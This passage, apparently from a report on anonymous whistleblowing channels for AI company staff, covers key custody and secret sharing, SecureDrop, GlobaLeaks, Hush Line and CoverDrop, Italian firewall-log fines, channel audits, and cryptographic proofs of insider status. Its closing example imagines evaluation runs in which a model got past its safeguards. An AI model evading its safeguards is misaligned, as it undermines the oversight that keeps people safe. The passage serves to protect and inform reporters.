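Neither the host's server nor any firewall or content delivery network (a service that relays web traffic) in front of it should have a record of the IP address a report came from. If the system emails the investigator the moment a report arrives, the company's mail server records when it came in. The system can avoid this by sending a message at the same hour every day, even when there is nothing new.

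The host should delete a report's encrypted text as soon as the recipient has a copy and the conversation is over, although the law may allow much longer retention. Italian law, for example, lets organisations keep a report for up to five years after they tell the reporter the outcome, according to *Parere sugli schemi di "Linee guida in materia di whistleblowing"* (2025), an opinion from Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy.

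The site gives the reporter a code instead of asking for an email address, so that the investigator can ask her questions. GlobaLeaks issues a random 16-digit receipt, and SecureDrop issues a seven-word codename. The reporter enters the code when she returns, then reads and answers the questions. AIWI's Third Opinion also uses a login code this way. If the channel also checks that she works at the company, that check creates a separate record, which needs its own protection.

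SecureDrop warns that anyone who has a source's codename can log in as her, read any replies she has not deleted, and show that she visited the site. It advises sources to memorise the codename and destroy any written copy. SecureDrop cannot reset a codename, so a source who forgets hers has to start again.

Journalists who use SecureDrop decrypt submissions on a laptop that never connects to a network. Few corporate investigators do this. If a report goes to the operator's own compliance team, it will probably end up on a computer that the operator's IT department administers, and someone in that department may be able to read it no matter how well the channel encrypted it in transit.

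### Who holds the key

Encryption protects a report only from people who don't have the key. If the host has the only key, it can read every report, and so can anyone who hacks it, pays it or obtains a court order against it. An operator whose contract entitles it to the host's data can get the reports without anyone's collusion.

If only the recipient has the key, the operator and the host can't read a stored report, even together, unless the recipient helps, voluntarily or under a court order. They could still compromise future reports by changing the web page. The arrangement also doesn't protect reports from the operator when the operator is the recipient, as it usually is with a company hotline.

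A recipient who loses their key can no longer read the reports. GlobaLeaks therefore offers *key escrow*, which gives an administrator a spare key that can open every account. GlobaLeaks recommends it for organisations worried about lost passwords, but advises against it where only the recipients should be able to read reports. Someone choosing a GlobaLeaks site should ask whether escrow is on and who has the spare key. If the operator's IT manager has it, the operator can read the reports even if every named recipient works elsewhere.

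Splitting the key among several people makes it harder both to misuse and to lose. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, an organisation can give out five shares so that any three holders can recover the key and any two learn nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that it takes three points to fix a quadratic curve. Take a toy key, the number 7, and arithmetic that starts again from zero at 17, as a clock does at 12. Pick two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and form the curve

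f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

The five holders receive the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The key is f(0), the curve's value at zero. The first three holders can find it with the standard formula for a curve through three points, which here gives 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. The first two holders alone cannot find it, because each possible key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one curve through their two points. Real systems use far larger numbers.

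| Who has the key | Who can read a stored report alone | Who must collude or be compelled | What happens if a key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | The host | The host | Every report is lost, unless the host has a backup of the key |
| The recipient | The recipient | The recipient | Every report is lost |
| The recipient, with an escrow key | The recipient or the administrator | Either of them | The other can still open the reports |
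| Any 3 of 5 holders | Nobody | Three holders, and whoever stores the encrypted reports | Nothing, until three shares are gone |

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure from the operator. If the five holders decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. The same calculation works for losing keys. But if all five are employees who would obey the same executive, the chance that they give in is 10%, the same as for a single holder. The holders should therefore have different employers, and preferably be in different countries so that no single court has power over three of them. A company could choose one of its independent directors, a staff representative, a regulator's officer, a nonprofit and an outside lawyer whom the staff select.

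Someone who combines three shares has the whole key for a moment and could keep a copy. Some systems avoid this by having each holder partly decrypt the report with their own share, so the full key never exists in one place. Giving each report its own key, as GlobaLeaks does, also limits the damage from a copied key.

Assembling three people for every complaint would be slow. It would be more practical to let the investigator read the account immediately and split only the key to the reporter's name, if she gave one. Garante Privacy mentions a similar arrangement for paper reports, in which two sealed envelopes keep the name apart from the account.

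### SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks, Hush Line and commercial hotlines

More than 60 major newsrooms use SecureDrop, according to the Tor Project. Each newsroom runs its own servers, so there is no outside host to approach. But SecureDrop does not yet encrypt reports in the browser. According to its threat model, which was written for an early version, the server handles each submission in readable form before encrypting it so that only the key on the offline laptop can decrypt it. Readable text can remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. A thief who takes the server while it is switched off gets only encrypted submissions, but an intruder who controls it while it is running can read new ones as they arrive. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop* (2025) lists end-to-end encryption between source and journalist among its plans for the next generation of the system.

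The threat model also assumes that the organisation running SecureDrop wants to keep its sources anonymous and will resist demands to identify them. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper but would be a poor one for an AI company receiving complaints about itself, so a regulator or nonprofit is better suited to run SecureDrop.

GlobaLeaks creates its encryption keys on the server, which implies that whoever controls the server when a report arrives could copy the report. Once stored, the report is hard to open without a recipient's password or the reporter's receipt. There are 10¹⁶ possible receipts, and deriving a key from one takes about a second and 128 megabytes of memory. A million computers, each making one attempt a second, would need about 317 years to try them all. However, GlobaLeaks also stores a separate login record, and checking a guess against it takes less work, so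 someone who stole the database would probably attack that record first and need less time.

Much depends on how the organisation sets up the software. GlobaLeaks' *Threat Model* is written for organisations that must assess their own risks and configure the system accordingly. One risk is that some networks have a proxy that decrypts web traffic and logs parts of it, including the code that identifies a visitor's session. According to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*, the software ties each session to a secret in the visitor's browser, so someone who copies the code cannot take over the session. The proxy's log still shows that the visit took place.

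Hush Line is simpler. Privacy Guides' *Hush Line review* (2026) presents it as an accessible tip line for journalists and lawyers, among options that range from a plain Signal account to SecureDrop. Hush Line lists usability first among its design priorities and the whistleblower's anonymity fifth. Senders don't need an account. The hosted service removes internet addresses and country codes from its access logs, and the Hush Line threat model recommends Tor to hide the visit from people watching the network. It also encourages recipients to add their own encryption key. If a recipient hasn't added one, messages are protected only by the database's encryption, and the key to the database is on Hush Line's server.

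The project's disclosures are "one-way", according to a copy of its description at Ecosyste.ms. An investigator who needed to ask which version of a model failed would be able to do so only if the reporter had left a safe way to be contacted.

Commercial hotlines publish less about how they work. The German vendor hintbox promises in a promotional article, *Italian data protection supervisory authority*, that it encrypts reports all the way from the whistleblower to the compliance officer and does not store IP addresses. EQS, whose platform OpenAI uses, makes similar claims.

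| System | Can the host read a report as it arrives? | Who can open it later | Reporter's address | Two-way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Yes, but the newsroom is its own host | Journalists with the offline laptop | Never reaches the server | Yes, with a codename |
| GlobaLeaks | Apparently yes, because the server creates the keys | Recipients; administrators, if escrow is on | Depends on the set-up and on whether she uses Tor | Yes, with a receipt |
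| Hush Line | Designed not to, if the recipient has added a key | The recipient | Removed from access logs | Described as one-way |
| Commercial hotlines | The vendors say no | The customer, usually the operator | The vendors say they do not store it | Usually |

Independent experts have checked some of this software. In February 2026, two testers examined SecureDrop's new app for journalists over nearly three weeks. X41 D-Sec's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* reports one medium-severity problem and three low-severity ones. The most serious would have let an attacker read, change or delete data, but only after taking over the component that passes traffic between the server and the app. An earlier audit of SecureDrop found three vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed in version 2.10.0, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha*.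 The security firm 7ASecurity listed a leak of the key that opens submissions among the threats to the system.

Subgraph (2024) audited Hush Line in two phases. Its report tracks fixes in areas such as the database, limits on repeated requests, and the separation of customers who share a server. GlobaLeaks says it developed and validated its encryption with the Open Technology Fund, which finances internet freedom tools.

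These audits are good evidence about the code, but they can't show whether a particular organisation has installed it properly or what the organisation's firewall records about the people who use it.

### Hiding the report in a newspaper app

Everything described so far involves a visible event, such as a visit to a reporting site or the use of Tor. *CoverDrop* (2022), by Beresford, Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, proposes avoiding this by putting the channel inside an app that many people already use for something else. The work grew out of two workshops with British news organisations. The researchers concluded that the weakest point was the first contact between a source and a journalist, before the two have agreed on a safe way to talk.

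In CoverDrop, every copy of a news organisation's app regularly sends a small encrypted message to the organisation's server, called the CoverNode. Nearly all of these messages are decoys. Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop* explains that when a reader writes to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of the next decoy. Someone watching the network therefore sees the same traffic from a whistleblower as from any other reader. In the original design, the CoverNode waits until it has collected enough messages, then mixes them and sends them on together, so that an observer cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones.

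*The Guardian* launched the system in its mobile app on 9 June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Guardian launches messaging tech for whistleblowers developed by researchers here*. The decoys still work when messages pass through cloud servers that the newspaper doesn't control.

CoverDrop's main drawback is that it can carry very little data. *CoverDrop*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the messages have to be small and infrequent because ordinary readers pay for the data. At one kilobyte an hour, for example, a five-megabyte spreadsheet would take about seven months to send. A source can use the app to introduce herself and arrange another way to send documents.

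*The Guardian*'s app on a personal phone would hide a whistleblower at an AI company even on the office wifi, as long as enough of her colleagues use it too. It would not help on a phone that the company manages, since monitoring software could record the screen. It also connects her only with journalists. A regulator could commission a similar tool, but few people would install a regulator's app for any other reason, so the regulator would need to add the feature to an app that is already popular.

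### How the firewall gave staff away in Italy

Two cases in Italy show how an employer's own network can expose who uses a reporting channel. In the first, Bologna airport had bought an online reporting system from a supplier called aiComply. According to hintbox, the airport's firewall recorded which staff opened the reporting site and kept the records for 90 days. Each record included the device's internet address. The firewall was also linked to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts, so it added the employee's user name. Even personal devices left a record if they were on the airport's network.

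The supplier's system also sent reports over an unencrypted web connection and stored them unencrypted. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the airport argued the data was of "little use" to outsiders and the threat extremely unlikely. Because it handled few reports, the airport had also skipped the formal risk assessment required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Garante Privacy rejected these arguments and fined the airport €40,000 on 10 June 2021. It fined aiComply €20,000, partly because the company had no proper contracts with two other firms that handled the data, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines.

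In its defence, the airport considered only outsiders, but the people most likely to want a reporter's name were inside the airport, where the firewall logs were kept. According to Global Law Experts, a legal directory, the authority found that the logs made the other measures to protect reporters ineffective.

The second case, decided on 7 April 2022, concerned Perugia's public hospital and its software supplier, ISWEB. Here too, firewall logs recorded connections to the reporting application and could be used to trace staff, according to the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities. The hospital had not told employees how it would use their data, had not carried out a risk assessment, and had mishandled the login details when a new official took over the reports. ISWEB had no proper agreement with the company that hosted its servers. The hospital and ISWEB were each fined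 €40,000.

The hospital's application was based on open-source software, and Enforcement Tracker attributes the exposure to badly configured systems that staff used to reach the application. An audit of the application's code would probably have missed the problem. DataGuidance's *Italy* (2022) adds that the system contained no reports when the inspectors looked. The authority could impose a fine because the logs made it possible to trace reporters, even without evidence that anyone had done so.

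Such a log can reveal more than the report itself. In the earlier example of a company with 1,200 staff, three clues from the text narrowed the search to five people. If only four employees opened the reporting site in the week before the report arrived, the firewall log alone narrows the search to those four, which amounts to 8.2 bits of information. Anyone on both lists would be at serious risk of being identified.

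In an October 2025 opinion on new guidelines from Italy's anti-corruption authority, Garante Privacy agreed that nobody should be able to trace staff who use the channel from their employer's network, whether through the reporting platform or through equipment such as firewalls and proxies. It also considered ordinary email inadequate without extra safeguards, because mail systems routinely log who wrote to whom.

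Many employers probably still keep the records. Garante Privacy (2025) found that the Lombardy regional government's supplier stored staff browsing logs for 12 months. The case concerned general monitoring of employees, but a log of every site visited would include a reporting site. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Metadati*, the region could link the logs to individual employees through three outside providers. The authority ordered the region to cut the period to 90 days, after which it may keep only anonymised logs. Bologna airport kept its records for 90 days, which would be ample time to look for a whistleblower.

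An AI company's security team may object to exempting a reporting site from its logs, because an unmonitored site that accepts encrypted files would be ideal for stealing model weights. The company could limit uploads from the office to a few megabytes, which is enough for a report but far too little for a large model. It could also record the total amount of data sent to the site each day without recording who sent it. It should also tell staff that reporting from a personal device on a private network is safer than reporting from the office.

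### Testing the channel

An auditor can check much of this by sending test reports and looking for traces of them. Each report should contain a unique random phrase, and the auditor should note the exact time, the device, the account and the size of any attachment. The auditor should send the reports from several places, because each route leaves records in different systems.

| Where the test report comes from | Where to look | What counts as a failure |
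|---|---|---|
| Company laptop in the office | Monitoring software, site-name lookups, proxy, firewall | A user or device name beside the reporting site |
| Personal phone on the office wifi | Wifi logins, site-name lookups, firewall | A record linking the phone or its owner to the site |
| Company laptop at home | Monitoring software, the company's remote-access system | The same as in the office |
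| Personal device on a home network | The host's web server, firewall, content delivery network and backups | The home internet address |
| Tor Browser on a home network | The same systems at the host | The home internet address, or a link between the test report and another visit |

The auditor should also visit an ordinary website from each device at about the same time. If that visit is missing from the company's logs, the auditor may have the wrong logs and can't conclude anything from the absence of the reporting site. The auditor should search central archives as well as the firewall itself, since companies often copy logs to a separate security database.

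To find out where encryption happens, the auditor can submit a test report containing a random phrase and use the browser's developer tools to inspect what the page sends. If the phrase appears in readable form, the server receives the report unencrypted. If it does not appear, the auditor still has to check whose key the page used. A reporter with some technical skill can run the same test at home with an invented message.

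To test key custody, people should attempt what the system is supposed to prevent. The host should try to open a test report without the recipient's help. If the key is split into five shares and any three can open a report, two holders should try and fail, and then several different groups of three should try and succeed. After the deletion date, the auditor should ask the host to restore an old backup and search it for the test report.

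Finally, the auditor can ask the company's security team to find the sender. The auditor secretly picks one of 20 volunteers to send a report, and the security team has a day to name that person from the company's logs. Over 20 rounds, with a new random choice each time, guessing would produce about one correct answer. Four or more correct answers would happen by luck less than 2% of the time, so the channel would almost certainly be leaking. A score of zero would be encouraging, but with only 20 rounds the team's true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

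The tests could expose a real reporter if they search for everyone who visited the reporting site. An outside auditor should run the searches, limit them to the test devices and accounts, and give the company only the results. In the guessing game, the security team should work from an extract of only the volunteers' records, and the volunteers should agree not to use the channel for real reports during the test. The recipients need to know that tests are under way so that they don't investigate an invented danger. They should also be able to confirm with the auditor whether a particular report is real.

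Tests of this kind cannot rule out a log that the host has hidden, or one that somebody switches on later. The auditor should also inspect the settings, check who has permission to change them, and repeat the tests whenever the company replaces its firewall or the host changes supplier.

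## Proving that a reporter is an insider without naming them

If a channel records nothing about its senders, the recipient can't tell whether a report came from an engineer at the company or a prankster. A competitor or someone with a grudge could send a regulator an invented account of a failed safety test. The company could also send a false report to see what the recipient does with it. Proof that the sender works at the company rules out most outsiders and helps an official justify opening a case, though it doesn't show that the account is true.

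In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter urging both companies to reject the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI. The organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The anonymous signatures carry weight because the organisers checked them. But whoever did the checking presumably learned the names, so the signers' anonymity depends on what the organisers recorded.

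A recipient should ask only for proof that the reporter belongs to the largest group that would make the report credible. In the earlier example of a company with 1,200 staff, proof that the reporter works there reveals almost nothing new. Proof that she is one of the 60 people with access to a particular evaluation reveals far more, unless readers can already infer this because the report quotes the evaluation. Sometimes the recipient needs no proof about the reporter because it can check the report directly, as when a regulator can order the company to produce a test result.

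### Work email and login checks

A confirmation link sent to the reporter's work address passes through the company's mail server, which typically logs the sender, the recipient and the time. The log entry stays even if she deletes the message. A single search of the log for the channel's address would then list everyone who has registered.

A login through a company account is no better, because a company that uses Google for its staff accounts can look up who pressed a site's "Sign in with Google" button. According to Google's help page *OAuth log events*, administrators can search for the name of an outside app, the user who authorised it, the time and usually the IP address. They can also set alerts, so a security team could learn of a registration soon after it happens.

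A reporting channel should never write to a work address or accept a company login as proof that someone is an insider. It should use another check, then keep only the result and delete the evidence, because a folder of payslips or badge photographs would identify reporters to anyone who later got hold of it.

### A lawyer who vouches for the client

A reporter can prove who she is to a lawyer, who then vouches for her. *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers from the advocacy group Encode, notes that the SEC accepts private tips from people represented by a lawyer. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-9, the reporter fills in the tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity, certifies that the check was done, submits the tip without her name and keeps the signed original.

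The SEC learns the lawyer's name and has the lawyer's word that the client is real, and the employer learns nothing from the check. But if the SEC suspects that the client knowingly lied, it can demand the signed form, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. The client must also identify herself to the SEC before it will pay her an award.

A lawyer who has seen a reporter's contract and asked about the meeting she describes can confirm to an official that she was employed at the company and in a position to know what she reports. The lawyer can also pass the official's questions back to her. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform. Using a lawyer costs money and means relying on one person's discretion. The reporter also has to keep the lawyer's calls, invoices and appointments off her work devices.

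### Blind signatures

A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, lets an issuer sign a credential without seeing it. The usual comparison is an envelope lined with carbon paper. The employee writes a random number on a slip and seals it in the envelope, and the issuer checks her identity and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, which she later takes out and shows to someone else. The issuer can recognise its signature but can't tell which envelope the slip came from.

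Small numbers are enough to show the mathematics, using arithmetic that starts again from zero at 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the public power, 3.

1. The employee picks a random token, 3, and a blinding number, 2. She sends the issuer 3 × 2³ = 24.
2. The issuer confirms that she works at the company and signs 24. Since 24⁷ leaves 18, it returns 18.
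3. She divides by her blinding number and gets 9, which is a valid signature on her token, because 9³ leaves 3.

She later sends the channel 3 and 9 with her report. The issuer saw only 24 and 18, and a different token with a different blinding number could also have produced 24. Real keys have hundreds of digits.

Blind signatures work at scale. Apple's Private Relay, for example, uses them to check that someone is allowed to use the service without linking the check to what the person does there. No AI company or regulator appears to use blind signatures for whistleblowing.

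The operator is the obvious issuer of credentials because it knows who its employees are, but it would also know who had asked for one. If only 12 of the 1,200 staff ever asked, a report carrying a credential would narrow the search to those 12, giving away 6.6 bits of information about the reporter's identity. The operator should instead give everyone a credential automatically, for example with the first payslip of each year, so that holding one doesn't single anyone out. Even then, a reporter who has just collected her credential should wait before using it.

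An operator could also cheat by signing each employee's token with a different key and recording which key it used for whom. To prevent this, the channel should publish the one key it accepts, and the employee's software should check the signature on her token against that key as soon as she receives it. It is harder to stop an operator from signing any number of tokens for itself and using them to send false reports that appear to come from insiders.

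A union or a nonprofit could issue the credentials instead, after checking a contract or payslip on a video call. It would have to know whom it had checked, but not which of them had reported anything. If only a few employees signed up, its list would reveal nearly as much as the operator's, so it too would need a harmless reason for many employees to sign up.

### Ring signatures

A ring signature proves that one member of a listed group signed a message without revealing which one, and without anyone having to issue special credentials. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the idea with the example of a cabinet member who wants to leak a fact about the prime minister to a journalist. An ordinary digital signature would identify him, and an unsigned message would give the journalist no reason to believe it came from the cabinet, so he uses a ring signature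 that lists every cabinet member. The journalist can verify the signature and publish it, but could not name the source even if a judge demanded it.

The signer needs the public key of each person in the ring, but not their consent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a public rule that anyone can apply to a number but only its owner can reverse. Arithmetic again restarts at 33, and Ana's rule raises a number to the power 3, Ben's to the power 7 and Chloe's to the power 9. A public formula turns the text of the report into a target, say 20. A valid signature is a set of three numbers, one for each person, whose results add up to the target when each person's rule is applied to their number.

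To sign, Ben picks 2 for Ana and 4 for Chloe at random, and their rules turn these into 8 and 25. His own rule therefore has to produce 20 − 8 − 25 = −13, which is the same as 20 in this arithmetic. He uses his secret to work backwards and finds that 14 gives 20. The signature is 2, 14, 4.

A journalist can apply the three rules and confirm that 8 + 20 + 25 = 53, which leaves 20 when divided by 33. But Ana could have produced the same signature by picking 14 and 4 at random and solving for her own number, and so could Chloe. There are 33² = 1,089 valid signatures for this report, and each is equally likely no matter who signs. A signature based on simple addition is too easy to forge in practice, so Rivest and colleagues pass the values through a chain of encryption that loops back to its starting point.

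Someone who has only the signature can't guess which of the ring's r members signed with better than a 1 in r chance, no matter how much computing power they have. The contents of the report can still identify the signer in a ring of any size.

Most employees have no public key, and those who do may keep the matching private key on a company laptop. *Crypto-Book* (2014) addressed this by assigning keys to people's Facebook identities, so a user could sign a leaked document on behalf of any set of profiles. A regulator would need a ring of actual employees, but publishing their names would cast suspicion on people who knew nothing about the report.

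The original scheme also doesn't reveal whether two signatures came from the same person, so one employee could pose as ten. Later versions can detect when the same person signs twice, and the cryptocurrency Monero adopted one to stop people from spending the same coin twice. *Group signatures*, an older alternative, have a manager who sets up the group and can unmask any signer. Rivest and colleagues rejected them for their cabinet member because the prime minister might control the manager. An AI company acting as manager could likewise unmask an employee who reported it.

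### Zero-knowledge proofs from an email or a login

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. An employee could use one to show that she has a document only staff receive, without disclosing it.

Ordinary email can serve as that document. Under a standard called DKIM, a company's mail server adds a digital signature to its outgoing messages so that recipients can detect forged ones. *KeyForge* (2019) explains that these signatures also unintentionally let anyone confirm that a leaked email is genuine. WikiLeaks relies on this. An employee who forwarded a signed email would prove that she is an insider, but would also reveal her email address.

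*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hides the employee's email address. The software runs on her computer and checks the company's signature on the email. It then finds the part she wants to disclose, such as the domain after the @ sign, and produces a proof that reveals only that part. On a recent MacBook Pro this took about 4 to 33 seconds, depending on the size of the email and the proof system. If two employees disclose the same domain, nobody can tell their proofs apart.

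The employee should prove that both the sender's and the recipient's addresses are at the company, because job applicants and customers also receive email from it. Some internal messages may have no DKIM signature, since DKIM is meant for outgoing mail. An old email to all staff is a better choice than a new one because the employee doesn't have to ask anyone for it, though copying it to a personal device may leave a trace.

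Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers at both ends are honest. A whistleblower can't assume that, because her employer may run both. The company can have its server sign any message, so it could manufacture proofs for employees who don't exist. That would undermine the recipient's trust in the proofs, but would not by itself identify a real reporter.

However, the tag that some systems use to stop one person from posing as several could reveal who the reporter is. This tag, called a *nullifier*, is always the same for the same email. Londhe and colleagues warn that if the tag is derived from the email's text, a mail server that has seen the text may be able to link the tag to the user. An employer could compute the tag for every email in its archive and look for a match. Using an email sent to all staff with identical text would protect the reporter better, but everyone's tag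 might then be the same, in which case it could not distinguish one reporter from another.

A company could also make its old emails worthless as evidence. *KeyForge* proposes email signatures that stop being convincing after a while, to protect people whose emails are stolen and published. Some researchers have suggested that mail providers release their expired signing keys, which would have a similar effect because anyone could then forge an old message.

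An employee can also prove where she works with a login instead of an email. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes an app where people post anonymously as members of their company. When an employee signs in with Google, Google returns a signed token containing her name, email address, company domain and a fingerprint of her message. Her browser then proves that Google signed the token while revealing only the domain and the fingerprint. Fischietto's *How It Works* applies the same method to whistleblowing reports. *Nozee* describes a similar tool whose users, unlike those of the workplace forum Blind, never send their work email address to the server.

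These tools hide the employee's name from the app and its readers, but she still logs in through Google. If her employer uses Google for work accounts, the administrator's log will probably list the app beside her name, and the proof can't remove that entry. If only a few employees have ever used the app, the log is as revealing as a firewall log of visits to a reporting site.

Fischietto's design could also reveal to Google which of its own employees made a report. Google receives the fingerprint with the login request, and the same fingerprint later appears in public with the proof. If Google kept the request, it could match the two and identify the account. A designer could prevent this by mixing a random number into the fingerprint and keeping that number hidden inside the proof.

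*Analysis and Vulnerabilities in zkLogin* (Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog, 2026) found similar gaps in zkLogin, the most widely deployed system for proving possession of a login token. The paper concluded that the system's security and privacy depend on more than the zero-knowledge proof. Operators of a reporting channel advertised as "zero-knowledge" should therefore also explain who issues the login, who records it and who can see the fingerprint.

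| Method | What the verifier learns | What the employer can learn from the check | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a work address | Her address, and usually her name | That she registered, and when | Common |
| Company login | Her name and address | The app, the user, the time and usually the IP address | Common |
| Lawyer | The lawyer's name and assurance | Nothing | Anonymous tips to the SEC |
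| Blind signature | That the issuer vouched for the sender | If it is the issuer, who obtained a credential | Private Relay; apparently no whistleblowing channel |
| Ring signature | That someone on a list signed | Nothing beyond the list | Monero; research prototypes |
| Proof from an email | That the sender has a suitable company email | Nothing, unless it can recompute a tag | Open-source software |
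| Proof from a login | The company's domain | Who used the app, and when | StealthNote and similar tools |

For a report to a regulator today, a lawyer is the most practical choice, because officials already know how much to trust a lawyer's assurance. The cryptographic methods cost the reporter less, but an official would first have to accept them as evidence.

### Proving authorship later

A reporter who has hidden her identity may later need to prove that she made the report. To win a retaliation claim, she usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected that she had reported. The US Department of Labor's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints require this, for example. Under the EU Directive, once she has shown that she reported and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. A company that didn't know she had reported could say so in its defence.

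The better a channel hides a reporter's identity, the harder it is for her to prove that she was dismissed for reporting. If the company never learned who reported, it could not have dismissed her for that reason. If it identified her from its logs and kept quiet, the evidence that it knew is in its own files. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that regulators choose some audit targets at random, so that a company can't be sure whether a report prompted an audit. That would protect reporters, but it would also make a company more believable when it denied having suspected anyone.

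A *sealed commitment* lets a reporter prove later that she wrote a report, without identifying herself when she sends it. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file or, in practice, find a second file with the same fingerprint. With a standard formula called SHA-256, she would compute

fingerprint = SHA-256(report, name, secret value).

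The secret value is a long random number. If the fingerprint didn't include it, a company that had obtained the report could compute a fingerprint from the text and each of its 1,200 employees' names, and find the match in well under a second. If the secret value has 256 random bits, the company would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each name.

The reporter sends the fingerprint with her report, and the recipient records the date. The recipient can also send the fingerprint to an independent timestamping service, so that others don't have to trust the recipient about the date. The reporter keeps the secret value and an exact copy of the report somewhere her employer can't reach. NASA's aviation scheme does something similar on paper by returning to each reporter the part of the form with their name on it.

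Suppose she reports on 3 March.

| Date | Event | What it helps her prove |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She files the report and the fingerprint | That she had written the report by this date, once she reveals the secret value |
| 20 March | Her manager emails the team to ask who has been talking to the regulator | That the company was looking for the source, though not that it suspected her |
| 2 April | The company dismisses her | The date and nature of the harm |
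| 10 April | Her lawyer gives the company the report, her name and the secret value | That the company knew from 10 April, which is too late to explain the dismissal |

Anyone can now recompute the fingerprint and see that it matches the one from 3 March. This is strong evidence that she wrote the report, provided nobody else had the text by then. It doesn't show that the company knew she had written it on 2 April. To show that, she needs the manager's email, a record of a search through the access logs, or a colleague who heard her name mentioned.

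If she had expected the dismissal, she could have opened the commitment on 1 April. The company would then have known who she was before it acted, and would have found it harder to deny a connection between her report and the dismissal. But she would have permanently given up her anonymity, possibly to prevent a dismissal that was never going to happen. This decision is best made with a lawyer.

The recipient should accept only one fingerprint for each report. Otherwise a reporter could file one in her own name and others in the names of friends, and later open whichever proved useful. The reporter must keep the files unchanged, because changing even a comma in the report produces a different fingerprint. If the company finds the secret value on her laptop, it has proof that she wrote the report.

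Ring signatures can include a similar option. Rivest and colleagues suggest that the signer generate the other members' random numbers from a single secret seed, which she can reveal later to prove that she signed. Using a seed means that her anonymity no longer holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, who could in principle search for the seed.

### Reports that wait for a match

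Some people would report only if they knew they weren't alone. A *matching escrow* keeps each report sealed until someone else submits one about the same person or problem. The best-known example is Callisto, a US nonprofit that began with reports of sexual assault on college campuses. Data & Society's *Databite No. 56* describes an early version, in which students could store a timestamped record of an assault without reporting it, or place their own and the assailant's details in escrow. If another student named the same assailant, the system sent the details to the authorities.

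*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) presents a redesigned version for other settings, including sexual coercion at work. Rajan explains that only a lawyer called an Options Counselor can decrypt an entry, and only after a second user has named the same perpetrator. The lawyer contacts the two users separately and can then connect them with each other.

Secret sharing, which the previous section used to split a key among five people, can make such a lock. Two points fix a straight line, so the system can hide the key in a line and store one point with each entry. Take the line 7 + 3x, where 7 is the key and numbers wrap around to 0 at 17. The first entry contains the value at x = 1, which is 10, but a line with any key could pass through that point. The second contains the value at x = 2, which is 13, so the counsellor can now compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Both entries have to use the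 same line, so the software derives it from the perpetrator's identity. A server with its own secret has to take part, because otherwise an attacker could try every likely name.

Callisto also has to check its users. Accounts on Callisto Vault require an active .edu address, according to Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*. The university normally runs the mail server, but the accused is usually a person who has no access to it. An AI company that is the subject of a report might run the mail server itself, so the same check would be much riskier there.

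Matching works poorly when few people could report. Suppose that five people attended a meeting and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is 41%, but the chance that at least two do is only 8%. There is a 33% chance that exactly one person reports, in which case a true report would sit in escrow while the model went on sale. With 60 potential reporters, the chance of a match would be almost 99%.

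A match is also hard to define for a technical danger. Callisto compares people, who have names and usually online profiles. But two engineers might report the same flawed evaluation, one as a cybersecurity problem and the other as misleading a regulator. Narrow categories would miss that match, and categories broad enough to catch it would also match unrelated complaints. An escrow therefore suits repeated misconduct by a named executive better than a single unsafe release.

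A reporter should be able to set a date on which the escrow releases an urgent report even without a match. With a higher threshold, more reporters come forward together, which makes each of them safer, but a match is less likely. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* lists a service for group statements that reveals all the signers' names at once, but only after at least eight people have endorsed the statement. That threshold may be easy to reach for an open letter, but a report about a meeting of five people may never reach it.

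A company that suspects someone has reported an executive could also try to trigger a match by having a loyal employee file a false complaint about the same executive and wait for an introduction. Proof of employment would not stop this, because the employee really works there. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a system that keeps both accuser and accused confidential until enough accusations arrive, and makes false ones traceable. Traceability might deter planted complaints, but it also lets somebody identify an honest reporter whose accusation they judge to be false. More simply, the counsellor could question each person separately and introduce them only if both accounts are credible and both people agree.

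## Investigating a report without exposing its source

To act on a report, a compliance team has to use its details, and each use can show someone at the company what the team knows. Suppose an engineer at the company with 1,200 staff writes through the anonymous line: "At Tuesday's meeting the head of cyber evaluations told us to leave 14 runs out of the release report. In those runs the model got past its safeguards. I objected." An investigator needs to see the runs, the release report and any record of the meeting. But if the investigator asks the head of evaluations for all three, he will know that the complaint came from one of five people, and he will remember who objected.

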